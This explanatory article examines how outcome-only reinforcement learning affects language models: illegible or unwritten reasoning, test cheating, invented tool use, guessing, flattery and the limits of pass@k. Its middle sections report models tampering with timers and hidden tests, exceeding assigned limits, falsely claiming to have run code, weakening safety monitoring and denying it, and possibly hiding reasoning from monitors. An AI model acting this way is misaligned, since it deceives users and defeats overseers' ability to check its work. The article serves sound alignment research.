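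Jose also considered two less direct uses for the odd words. They might be vestigial, habits from training that add nothing to the argument, but could still help by giving the network more processing time before it answers. If so, meaningless filler might work equally well. Or the text might contain a hidden message (steganography), which a paraphrase would probably destroy. Outsiders can't easily run these tests on o3, because they would need to edit reasoning that OpenAI doesn't show them.

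Later fine-tuning is a better explanation for o3's repetition. In the forum exchange, Schoen reported that the repeated strings of odd words came almost entirely from safety training after the main reinforcement learning, which Schoen had not expected. The safety training included supervised fine-tuning on the reasoning text. Before that training, o3 already used words in unusual ways but seldom got stuck repeating them. The repetition therefore provides little evidence about outcome-only rewards, though the unusual word use may still be one of their effects.

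### Why other models stayed readable

In the same exchange, nostalgebraist argued that o3 was an exception. Reasoning models from Google, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and several other developers write their reasoning in much more ordinary English, and some of them are more capable than o3. On this view, the style of reasoning depends on the starting model and the details of training, not on the reward.

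Schoen replied that models with readable reasoning are weak evidence unless we know how their developers treated the reasoning text. R1 learned from solutions that people had cleaned up. Anthropic had accidentally let the graders of several Claude models see the reasoning in some training episodes, so training may have rewarded reasoning that looked acceptable. Schoen suspected that later models also inherited a readable style by learning from the reasoning of earlier ones.

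Training can affect a model's reasoning even when the grader never sees it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* demonstrates two ways this can happen. First, a model that learns to write safe-looking answers may start to write safe-looking reasoning too. Second, each token depends on those before it, so safe-looking reasoning can make a safe-looking answer more likely, and training then reinforces both. Rewards for clear answers might similarly keep reasoning readable, although the experiments concerned safety.

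nostalgebraist objected that Schoen's position might be impossible to refute. An illegible model would count in its favour, while a legible one could always have had some undisclosed training that made it readable. This is a serious problem for most commercial models, whose developers keep the details of training secret.

R1-Zero is a partial test of how outcome-only training affects reasoning text, because DeepSeek disclosed its reward and did nothing to make its reasoning readable. The model mixed languages and was often hard to follow, but nostalgebraist recalled its reasoning as much more legible than o3's. Outcome-only training can therefore make reasoning less readable, but R1-Zero is little evidence that it normally leads to writing like o3's.

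In the podcast interview, Schoen argued that messy reasoning is a better sign than polished reasoning, because a polished style may mean that the model has learned to make its reasoning look acceptable. However, messiness doesn't prove that the developer left the text alone, since fine-tuning on o3's reasoning made it more repetitive.

One of OpenAI and Apollo's tests tempts a model to falsify a log. Before safety training, o3 wrote about graders or monitoring in 54.9% of rollouts and misbehaved in 95.2%. For the released version, these figures were 2.7% and 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether o3 had stopped reasoning about graders or had only stopped writing that reasoning down.

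### Reasoning without writing it down

By late 2026, much of the concern had moved from strange text to reasoning that leaves no text. In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers believed OpenAI's Astra model did less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written a 2025 paper that asked developers to report this kind of change.

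Earlier evidence was more reassuring. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use didn't seem to make models much harder to monitor.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., November 2026) connected the ability to reason without writing to progress in pretraining. The study used perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Base models with lower perplexity led to models that reasoned better without written steps, and some changes to the network's design also improved this ability.

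Reinforcement learning, along with training on text written by other models, could increase a model's ability to control what its chain of thought shows. Wang and colleagues call this ability an imperfect proxy for monitorability, but they expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected further evidence of the link with pretraining. The post urges all leading developers to publish their base models' perplexities beside measurements of how long a task their models can handle without written reasoning.

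The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, similarly found that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

Outcome-only reward is therefore not the main source of a model's ability to reason without writing, but it gives the model no direct incentive to write out steps it doesn't need. Yu and colleagues had already seen this in small models, on puzzles where reasoning text didn't improve accuracy. As pretraining improves, reasoning text may stop helping on harder tasks too. Rewarding written steps would keep the model writing them, but it wouldn't ensure that the model used them to reach its answer.

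## Gamed tests, invented actions and guesses in released models

Odd actions affect users more directly than odd reasoning text, and they have several causes. A coding agent may tamper with its own timer because the scoring program accepts the false time. A chatbot may falsely claim to have run a program because its training never compared such claims with what it did. Both problems can arise when a reward ignores the steps a model took. When a model guesses a stranger's birthday, the fault lies instead in how developers score the final answer. Other habits spread because a reward directly favoured them.

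### How often models game tests

Before releasing o3, OpenAI gave early versions to METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do by themselves. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* reports that METR detected reward hacking in about 1% of o3's attempts at its tasks. The rate varied widely between tasks. When asked to make an operation run faster on a graphics chip, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs. One method was to patch the timing functions so that they recorded almost no time.

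By June 2026, cheating had become common enough to make the measurements unreliable. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same software. In one task, Sol hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time. METR's estimate for Sol depended mainly on how it scored the model's cheating.

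| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. It also warns that the cheating rate depends partly on the prompts and task wording, so a higher rate isn't necessarily due to the model's training alone.

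Cheating seems to be concentrated in difficult work. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* cites METR's finding that 16% of successful runs on its hardest tasks involved cheating. GRPO's arithmetic suggests one reason. If all 16 attempts at a problem pass and one of them cheats, the cheating attempt gets no advantage over the honest ones. But if 15 honest attempts fail and one cheating attempt passes, the cheating attempt gets an advantage of +3.87 and each honest attempt gets −0.26. Training therefore rewards cheating most on hard problems with weak checks. OpenAI hasn't disclosed its formula, but any method that favours better-scoring attempts has the same tendency.

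In an extreme case, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) accidentally gave a model an impossible task. The model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's testing systems, and set off a security alert. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) covers tests in which models have to find a hidden string of characters by hacking a simulated network, within stated limits. Every model AISI checked sometimes tried to go outside those limits. When asked afterwards, the models called their actions wrong less than half the time.

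Cheating rates did not consistently rise or fall with model capability. AISI concludes that the details of training, including alignment training, have a large influence on how often models cheat. Its counts come from an automated monitor that may miss some attempts, so the true rates could be higher.

### Does reinforcement learning cause the cheating?

According to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026), Anthropic attributes some of Claude Sonnet 3.7's behaviour on coding problems to its reinforcement learning. The model sometimes wrote code that handled only the particular test cases, and training had rewarded it for doing so.

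To see whether the link is general, the three researchers compared four pairs of open models from before and after reinforcement learning, which in every case included RLVR on maths and coding problems. They tested the models in eight settings where an unintended action scores well. In one, a model writes a program and sees its test results, but one test expects a wrong output. The model can withdraw or cheat by making its program produce that output. In another, the model has to record sales on the last day of the quarter and can reach its quota only by logging an invalid sale.

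The later model in every pair cheated more often, by 32% to 170% in relative terms. A cheating rate of 10%, for example, would have risen to between 13.2% and 27%. Averaged over the pairs, cheating rose by 301% in the coding settings and by 43% in the others. The larger rise in coding is consistent with the content of the training, and the rise elsewhere suggests that cheating can spread to other kinds of task.

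The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the outcome-only reward. Some of the later models had also trained against learned scorers on a wider range of tasks, and one had also learned from preferred responses. Greater ability explains part of the increase too, since some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to cheat. Longer reasoning is a less likely explanation. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that more reasoning raised the rate of cheating only slightly across six models, and two Claude models cheated at least as often with no reasoning as with any amount of it.

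EleutherAI, an open research group, tried to produce reward hacking on purpose and got a weaker result. Its *Investigating reward hacking* (2025) describes about 750 coding problems whose answer-checking programs contain 26 kinds of loophole. The group trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters against these faulty checkers. Unless the prompt told the models to look for loopholes, they learned to exploit them very slowly or not at all. Many apparent hacks were genuine attempts at a solution, with bugs that the weak tests had missed.

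The group then trained the models with supervised fine-tuning on 371 examples of 13 kinds of loophole, and tested them on the other 13. When asked to look for loopholes, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. Without being asked, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25%, while Qwen exploited fewer than 5%.

Reward hacking therefore requires both a faulty check and a model that tries the hack during training. The base model largely determines how often it does. The shortage of successes that Karpathy described for useful skills also makes harmful ones harder to learn, but this protection weakens as models get better at finding loopholes.

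Developers can also train the habit away, or at least reduce its visible signs. OpenAI built a test of whether a model exceeds its assigned limits when its task is difficult or impossible. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48.2% of cases without its production safeguards, while the later GPT-6 Astra never did. This drop shows that reinforcement learning does not make a high rate inevitable.

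However, a score of zero may not mean that a model behaves well. In Astra's system card, OpenAI acknowledges that the model's awareness of being tested limits what the alignment tests show, and that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. When METR tested Sol earlier, it found the model's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had noticed and reported it. METR wrote that much less misbehaviour in a later model might mean that the model had learned to avoid detection.

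### Actions that never happened

Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues (2025), of the research organisation Transluce, found in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* that the version of o3 they tested often told users it had run code, though it had no tool for doing so. In one conversation, it claimed to have run a program on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT and copied the numbers into its answer. When users questioned its claims, it often defended them with more invented details. OpenAI's earlier reasoning models made similar claims, and did so more often than its non-reasoning models.

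Nathan Lambert, who helped to develop the *Tulu 3* recipe, suggested a cause in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3*. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to teach o3 when to call tools, such as a web search or a program that runs code. Lambert wrote that training may have rewarded successful calls, and that the checker may sometimes have accepted a fake call as real. After a few such rewards, the model would learn to keep faking calls. This is a conjecture, and OpenAI has not published the details needed to test it. Lambert also suspected that OpenAI had supplemented its maths and code checks with softer ones, such as language models acting as judges.

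False claims could also earn rewards even when the checker makes no mistake. Suppose a model multiplies two numbers correctly in its reasoning and then writes that it got the result by running Python. The answer is right, so the model gets the full outcome-only reward, and the false claim gets the same advantage as the calculation. Over many rollouts, training favours the claim only if it is more common among correct answers than wrong ones. That could happen if pretending to run a program leads the model to work through the calculation line by line, a possibility that Chowdhury and colleagues raised.

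Other explanations don't involve the reward. Programmers often write online that they ran some code on their laptop, and a model trained on their writing may say the same when it isn't true. The software around o3 also removed its earlier reasoning from the conversation after each answer. If a user then asked how the model had got a number, it no longer had access to that reasoning and could only decline to explain or invent an account.

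If imitation of human writing is the main cause of the false claims, they should already be common before reinforcement learning. If rewards are the main cause, the claims should become more common during reinforcement learning, especially on tasks where they accompany correct answers. OpenAI could check this on saved versions of o3, as it did for the model's strange vocabulary.

The reason for making something up is much clearer in one of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' settings, where Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to summarise several articles but one of the files was empty. The model read the scoring program, found that it checked only the format of the answers, and made up a summary of the missing article. This earned a higher score, whereas o3 had little to gain by claiming to own a laptop.

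According to R&D World, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) acknowledges cases of "cheating on tasks and fabricating research results". The card's section on coding agents reports that the new models were more likely than GPT-5.5 to take or attempt actions the user hadn't asked for, though the rate was still low.

Lambert sees o3's inventions as another case of over-optimisation, which occurs when a training method is strong enough to exploit faults in its reward or environment. In his own early work, a simulated animal that was supposed to learn to run reached a high speed by turning cartwheels. Later, chatbots trained against learned models of human preference could end up repeating random words. Lambert thinks verifiable rewards make models more effective at their tasks but stranger, and worse at explaining what they have done.

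Lambert's *Lecture 9* distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised model improves at what the reward measures, even on new examples, but that measure no longer matches what people want. Training on more varied problems of the same kind may therefore cure overfitting without fixing a faulty reward.

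His account fits the first claim about outcome-only rewards, except for his statement that the new kind of over-optimisation doesn't make models worse at outcomes. That is true when a model reaches the right answer and misdescribes how it did so, but not when o3 changes a timer, because the user wanted faster code and didn't get it.

False claims about using tools should be easier to correct than unsound reasoning. As Lambert points out, the system that runs the tools can always confirm whether an action took place, and developers can use this check in training. It would be a process reward that needs no learned judge, so the model couldn't earn it with convincing language. But it would cover only actions inside the system, so a claim to have telephoned a café would need another kind of check.

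### Why right-or-wrong grading favours guesses

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain guessing in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Suppose a model is 20% confident of an answer. If a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, the guess earns 0.2 on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. If a wrong answer costs 3 points, the guess earns 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2, and admitting ignorance is much better. In general, if p is the chance of being right and c is the penalty for an error, a guess earns

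p − c · (1 − p),

which is above zero only when p is greater than c / (1 + c). A penalty of 1 makes an answer worthwhile above 50% confidence, and a penalty of 3 makes it worthwhile above 75%. With no penalty, any chance of success is enough.

The same arithmetic applies inside a training group. In 16 rollouts for one question, a model might guess 15 times, get three of those guesses right, and say "I don't know" once. Under right-or-wrong grading, the "I don't know" gets an advantage of −0.48, the same as a wrong guess. With a penalty of 3 for errors, it gets +1.26 and each wrong guess gets −0.57. The right guesses still get a positive advantage, but the advantages of all 15 guesses add up to a negative number, so training shifts the model from guessing towards saying "I don't know".

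This scoring still depends only on the final answer. Developers can therefore correct guessing without looking at the reasoning, unlike an unsound method that reaches a correct result. Guessing also starts before reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues show that pretraining makes some errors likely even when the training text contains none, particularly about facts that appear only once. They mainly criticise grading in the public benchmarks that developers use to compare models, and they propose stating the penalty for errors in each question's instructions.

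OpenAI's figures for o1 and o3 illustrate the trade-off on PersonQA, a set of questions about people based on public facts. The first two rows below come from OpenAI's card for o3, and the other rows follow from them if both figures are shares of all the questions.

| PersonQA | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 47% | 59% |
| Invented (hallucinated) | 16% | 33% |
| Neither | 37% | 8% |
| Average score, no penalty for errors | 0.47 | 0.59 |
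| Average score, penalty of 1 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Average score, penalty of 3 | −0.01 | −0.40 |

The later model scores higher with no penalty and lower with any penalty above about 0.7. OpenAI observes that o3 makes more claims overall, and so more correct and more incorrect ones, but says the cause needs further research. Right-or-wrong rewards would produce this pattern, but the two models may differ in many other ways, so it doesn't prove that the rewards caused it.

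Controlled experiments give firmer evidence. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) built a set of unsolvable maths problems, such as ones missing a necessary fact. After ordinary reinforcement learning on solvable problems, models declined to answer the unsolvable ones more than 80% less often. Declining to answer a solvable problem always gets no reward, so the model learns not to decline, and this carries over to problems where declining is right.

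They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unsolvable ones, for which the correct response was to admit ignorance. The models largely went back to declining to answer, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems. This keeps the right-or-wrong score and changes only the questions. It works where the developer knows that a question has no answer, which is easier to arrange with invented maths problems than with questions about the world.

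*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) changes the scoring so that a correct answer earns 1, an admission of ignorance 0 and a wrong answer −1. Across four sets of factual questions, this reduced hallucinations by 28.9% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning.

A finer method makes the model state its confidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) write q for the stated confidence and use

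reward = correct − (q − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence earns −0.81, and one given with 20% confidence earns −0.04. The model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of success. Ordinary reinforcement learning made models' confidence less reliable on unfamiliar tasks, while this reward made it more reliable without reducing accuracy.

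Changing the scoring can therefore fix much of the problem, but developers still have to choose the size of the penalty. A penalty that suits medical advice would make a model too cautious for brainstorming. New scoring also can't reinforce a response that never occurs, such as "I don't know" from a model that always guesses.

### A style that was itself rewarded

OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins for almost the opposite reason, because a reward did depend on how they wrote. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, an option that made the model playful and enthusiastic about science. A separate reward encouraged this style during training and happened to favour metaphors with creatures in them.

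After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more common. A later check found that the Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. On average, its responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did.

To find the cause, OpenAI compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the Nerdy reward scored the outputs with the creature words higher. This comes close to directly measuring how much training pushes a model towards a single feature. OpenAI could use the same comparison to learn whether its rewards favoured o3's odd vocabulary.

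The habit then spread beyond the Nerdy personality, where it had been rewarded. Mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in training samples without the Nerdy prompt as in samples with it. Some of the model's outputs also became examples for supervised fine-tuning, which made the words still more common. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026 and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training, so the company had to add an instruction to its coding agent. Willison (2026) published the wording, which also forbids mentioning raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons unless they are clearly relevant.

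GPT-4o's extreme flattery in April 2025 had a similar cause. OpenAI had added a reward learned from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and according to Lambert, it overpowered the main rewards. When a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, the model called the claim "incredibly powerful". Some expert testers had said the update felt off, but the standard test results looked good and OpenAI released it. The company withdrew the update three days later.

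Neither case supports the claim that unconstrained steps produce odd behaviour, because both habits were rewarded. The usual remedy is to add rewards for style or reasoning, but these cases, like those of models that learned to fool a judge, show that such rewards may encourage something the developer didn't intend. The spread of the goblins does support the broader point that a reward given in one setting can change behaviour in others.

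### What outsiders can't tell

From the outside, a habit that a reward favoured can look the same as one that arose by chance. Users noticed the goblins, but only OpenAI could identify the reward behind them, because it had the scores, training outputs and fine-tuning data. None of this material is public for most odd actions in commercial models.

A single response can also have several causes. When o3 gives a false fact about a person, pretraining may have failed to store the fact, right-or-wrong rewards may have discouraged the model from admitting that it didn't know, and a lenient judge may have preferred a confident tone. Removing one cause might reduce the errors without showing how much the others contributed. Tests of finished models can show how often a behaviour occurs and which prompts make it worse, but to measure how much each cause contributed, a developer would have to repeat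 the training with one reward changed at a time, which is expensive for a leading model.

Full access doesn't guarantee an explanation either. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested the agents might simply have been too persistent in pursuing their tasks, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

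## What a model must be able to do before outcome training helps

An outcome-only reward can reinforce only what a model already does sometimes. Karpathy's web agent almost never succeeded, so it learned almost nothing. Most language models start out more capable, and how much they gain depends on how often they succeed and which parts of a task they have already learned.

### How much one result can teach

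Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem that it solves 1% of the time. The chance that all eight fail is 0.99⁸, or 92%, and the model learns nothing when that happens. A problem that it solves 99% of the time is just as unhelpful, because there is a 92% chance that all eight attempts succeed, and the model learns nothing from that either.

Information theory gives another measure. If p is the pass rate, one right-or-wrong result carries an average of

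H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. The easier a result is to predict, the less it can teach.

| Pass rate | Groups of eight with both successes and failures | Information in one result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.01 bits |
| 1% | 7.7% | 0.08 bits |
| 10% | 57% | 0.47 bits |
| 50% | 99% | 1 bit |
| 90% | 57% | 0.47 bits |
| 99% | 7.7% | 0.08 bits |

At a pass rate of 1%, a failure gives the model only 0.014 bits of information and a success gives 6.6 bits, so the average attempt gives about 0.08 bits. Showing the model a correct answer to which it had assigned a probability of 1% can give it all 6.6 bits at once, about 80 times that average. At a pass rate of 50%, an attempt and a demonstration each give one bit.

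Outcome training provides even less information per token when rollouts are long. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that a model in the later part of pretraining can learn about 3 bits from each token. A reasoning rollout of more than 10,000 tokens provides a single bit, which is less than 0.0001 bits per token, and an agent's task may take a million tokens. The essay cautions that these figures are upper limits, and that a model may absorb much less in either kind of training. It adds that the bits differ in value, since the exact wording of a hasty online comment matters little, while success at a task nearly always matters.

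Developers can also spend more compute on extra attempts to get more successes. With 256 attempts per group instead of eight, only 8% of groups will contain no success on a problem with a 1% pass rate. But if the pass rate is one in a million, even groups of 256 will almost always contain no success.

This arithmetic treats each problem separately. But training on one problem can raise the pass rate on another, so a model may learn to solve hard problems by training on easier ones first. To find out when this works, researchers need to know exactly what the model had learned before outcome training.

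### Training just beyond the known range

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, obtained that knowledge by pretraining small models only on synthetic arithmetic problems. The models had 100 million parameters and learned from 10 billion tokens. A program generated each problem as a network of quantities linked by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, then turned it into a story about zoo animals, schools or a film festival. In one story, a city has 22 schools, and the solver must first use facts about other cities to work out that 16 of them are medical schools. The other six are elementary and high schools, with two more elementary schools than high schools, so there are two high schools.

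The number of operations sets the difficulty. Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations, and by the end of it the models solved nearly all of these at least once in 128 attempts. They sometimes solved problems with 11 to 14 operations and almost never solved those with 15 to 20. The researchers counted a solution as correct only if a program could match both the answer and every step to the original network, so their pass@128 excludes correct answers reached through faulty steps.

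They then ran GRPO on about 200,000 problems from one of four ranges: 7 to 10 operations, 9 to 12, 11 to 14, or 17 to 20. On the familiar problems, every version raised pass@1 and none raised pass@128, so the models had become more reliable at what they could already do. On harder problems, training with 11 to 14 operations consistently raised pass@128, by as much as 42%. Rewards hardly rose during training on the easiest or the hardest range.

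Training on problems of 11 to 14 operations even helped with problems of 15 to 20 operations, which this training did not include and the base model almost never solved. Judging by how well the models predicted solutions in that range, it helped more than training on 17 to 20 operations did. This is because the model had almost no successes to learn from on the hardest problems, whereas it could use the intermediate ones to practise building longer chains from operations it already knew.

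The gain from reinforcement learning also depended on the pretraining mix. When about a fifth of the pretraining problems came from the upper end of the 2-to-10-operation range, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations by more than 22 points, the largest gain in that comparison. With more of these harder problems in pretraining, reinforcement learning added less, but the final model was better. A large gain can therefore mean that earlier training left the model with a lot still to learn.

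### How little exposure is enough

In a second experiment, Zhang, Neubig and Yue tested whether a skill learned in one setting would transfer to another. They pretrained models on zoo problems of every length up to 20 operations, and on school problems with only two operations. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on equal numbers of zoo and school problems of every length.

When school problems made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the models failed to learn the longer ones. When they made up 1%, the models learned to solve those with up to 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by as much as 60%. The models had learned long calculations from the zoo stories and school vocabulary from the short examples, and reinforcement learning taught them to combine the two.

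The amount of exposure a model needs depends on what the examples contain and on which problems the later training uses, so 1% is not a general threshold. In another version of the experiment, school problems made up only 0.1% of pretraining but came in every length, and transfer was substantial even when reinforcement learning used no school problems. When two-operation school problems made up 1% of pretraining, reinforcement learning on zoo problems alone produced little transfer. Making a tenth of the reinforcement learning problems about schools, instead of none, raised pass@128 by more than 76 points.

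### Dividing the work between mid-training and reinforcement learning

Mid-training can supply missing preparation, but it uses computing power that could have gone to reinforcement learning. To compare them fairly, Zhang, Neubig and Yue converted both into the same unit. Ordinary training on a token costs about 6 operations per parameter. In reinforcement learning, writing the token costs 2, comparing it with the reference model costs 2 and learning from it costs 6, for a total of 10. The equivalent number of mid-training tokens is therefore

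(10/6) · (number of problems) · (rollouts per problem) · (tokens per rollout).

With six rollouts per problem and 2,048 tokens per rollout, 102,400 problems cost as much as mid-training on 2.1 billion tokens.

The best split between mid-training and reinforcement learning depended on the difficulty of the problems. Spending 80% on mid-training and 20% on reinforcement learning gave the highest pass@1 on problems with 11 to 14 operations, the range both stages mainly covered. The reverse split worked better on the hardest problems, which had 15 to 20 operations. On these, combining the two stages beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8%.

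The advantage did not hold for every measure at every budget. Once the budget reached 8.4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning alone gave the best pass@128 on the hardest problems, though mid-training still helped pass@1. In this setting, then, mid-training mostly saved computing power, because the models already knew the basic operations and could eventually find the longer combinations without it.

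The team also rewarded the steps, using the same program that checked solutions. This improved pass@1 on the hardest problems by 4% to 5% and reduced errors in the structure of the reasoning. The best mixture gave 80% of the weight to the steps and 20% to the answer. Rewarding a correct answer only when every step was right also worked well. The program had access to the true network behind each problem, so there were no grading mistakes for the models to exploit.

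Control over what the models learned makes these experiments convincing, but it also makes the results harder to apply to commercial models. The experimental models were trained only on arithmetic stories, with a vocabulary of 2,200 tokens. A commercial model has far more partial knowledge to build a solution from, and its developers can't list everything it has learned.

### New abilities or better use of old ones

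With ordinary models, researchers have to infer the base model's abilities from its attempts. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RLVR by giving both hundreds of attempts at each problem. The trained models solved more problems when given a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one set of maths and science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9% at 128 attempts.

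The pattern held for several sizes of Qwen2.5 and a Llama model, and for coding and visual problems as well as maths. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. This can happen if training concentrates on problems that the model already solves fairly often. Suppose a base model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 1% of the time, and training raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 10.5% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%.

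Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes models find solutions more efficiently without giving them new ways to reason. In a second test that supported this conclusion, they measured the probability that the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions. These were about as probable as the likelier solutions that the base model generated itself, although the test covered only two problems.

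Lucky guesses could have inflated the base models' results, as Wen and colleagues later argued. Yue and colleagues checked some solutions by hand. Among the hardest school word problems each model solved, they found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 from the base model and 23 of 25 from the trained model. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the figures were five of six and four of six. These checks show that many of the base model's rare successes were genuine, but they covered too few problems to overturn Wen and colleagues' finding about the AIME. The coding results are harder to dismiss, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance.

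Other experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can produce new abilities. Zhang, Neubig and Yue cite ProRL, an unusually long reinforcement learning run that made large gains on synthetic reasoning tasks where the base model was weak. They also cite work by Yuan and colleagues on combining functions. A model might know how to apply each of two rules to a piece of text but fail to apply one to the result of the other. After reinforcement learning, Yuan and colleagues' models could handle combinations that were absent from their training and that the base model could not manage.

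The two groups of results are compatible if they come from different levels of difficulty, as Zhang, Neubig and Yue propose. In their explanation, popular maths and coding tests cover material that pretraining has already taught well, so reinforcement learning mainly improves reliability there, while the synthetic tasks leave room for new combinations. Their own models showed both patterns when only the difficulty changed.

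### A few decisions that change the answer

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested whether RLVR is simply "sharpening", which would mean it only makes a model's likely outputs likelier. On 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, training had raised the pass@1 of their 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 10.0% to 19.3%. They sampled from the untrained model as if each output's probability had been raised to the fourth power, which strongly favours the likelier outputs. This brought no gain on the AIME problems, but on the easier MATH-500 it recovered about 18% of the improvement from reinforcement learning.

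The untrained model then wrote each solution, but wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, the solution used the trained model's. This happened at only about 4% of positions, yet it raised pass@1 to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training.

The trained model usually began with "Alright", and making the untrained model start the same way recovered 35% of the gain. Later choices were harder to copy. When a fixed rule inserted "Wait" after certain formulas, accuracy fell to 4.5%. The trained model used "Wait" nearly six times per solution, but apparently only where there was something to reconsider. Most of the tokens borrowed from the trained model were ordinary changes of wording.

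RLVR had therefore taught the model a small number of useful decisions that affected the rest of the solution. This is more than making common outputs more common, but it doesn't prove that the model had learned reasoning beyond the base model's ability. The base model could have made the same decisions by chance, only much less often.

The trained model's lead also disappeared with enough attempts. At 256 attempts, it solved 61.4% of the problems, the base model 61.6%, and the combination of the two 67.5%. The combination's lead over the trained model was statistically significant, but its lead over the base model fell just short of significance. Choosing one model or the other for each whole solution, in proportions that matched the combination's pass@1, solved only 61.5%. The trained model's useful decisions therefore seem separable from whatever made it lose its lead.

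### What pass@k can and cannot show

If the check is strict and k is a realistic number of attempts, a high pass@k is good evidence that the model can find a solution. But using that result directly requires a way to pick out the correct attempt, and someone who asks a question only once benefits from pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct.

Pass@k can't establish a firm limit on what a model can do. As Yue and colleagues acknowledge, even random typing would produce a correct solution if k were astronomically large. Suppose training raises a model's pass rate on a problem from one in 100,000 to 1%. Pass@256 then rises from 0.3% to 92%, which looks like a new ability. With a million attempts, the base model would almost certainly have succeeded too, and the same change would look like sharpening of an existing ability. The dispute over whether training creates new abilities is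 partly about how many attempts to allow before concluding that the base model lacks one.

The measure also mixes skill with variety, because more attempts help only if the model's answers vary. A fall in pass@256 may therefore mean that the model has stopped trying other approaches, even if it could still follow them when prompted. The success of the combined Qwen3 models suggests that this often happens.

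### How training loses variety

After training, the Qwen3 model's solutions were much more alike. Across 16 solutions to the same problem, the base model averaged 15.6 different openings and the trained model averaged 3.2. The average number of different final answers fell less, from 9.4 to 8.0.

In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) compared how many training problems a model had solved at least once during training with how many the base model solved in the same number of attempts. The model in training was ahead at first, but then solved new problems more slowly and ended up behind.

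As the model settled on one answer to the problems it could solve, the researchers found that it also gave fewer different answers to the problems it had not yet solved. If training on one problem did not affect the others, the model's behaviour on unsolved problems would have stayed the same as the base model's. Huang and colleagues' calculation, in which an update to one rollout changes the probability of another, shows how this loss of variety can spread between problems.

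The remedy that Song, Kempe and Munos tried depends only on the final answer. They added a bonus for answers that the model had rarely given to a problem:

bonus = min(1, 1/√N) − 0.5,

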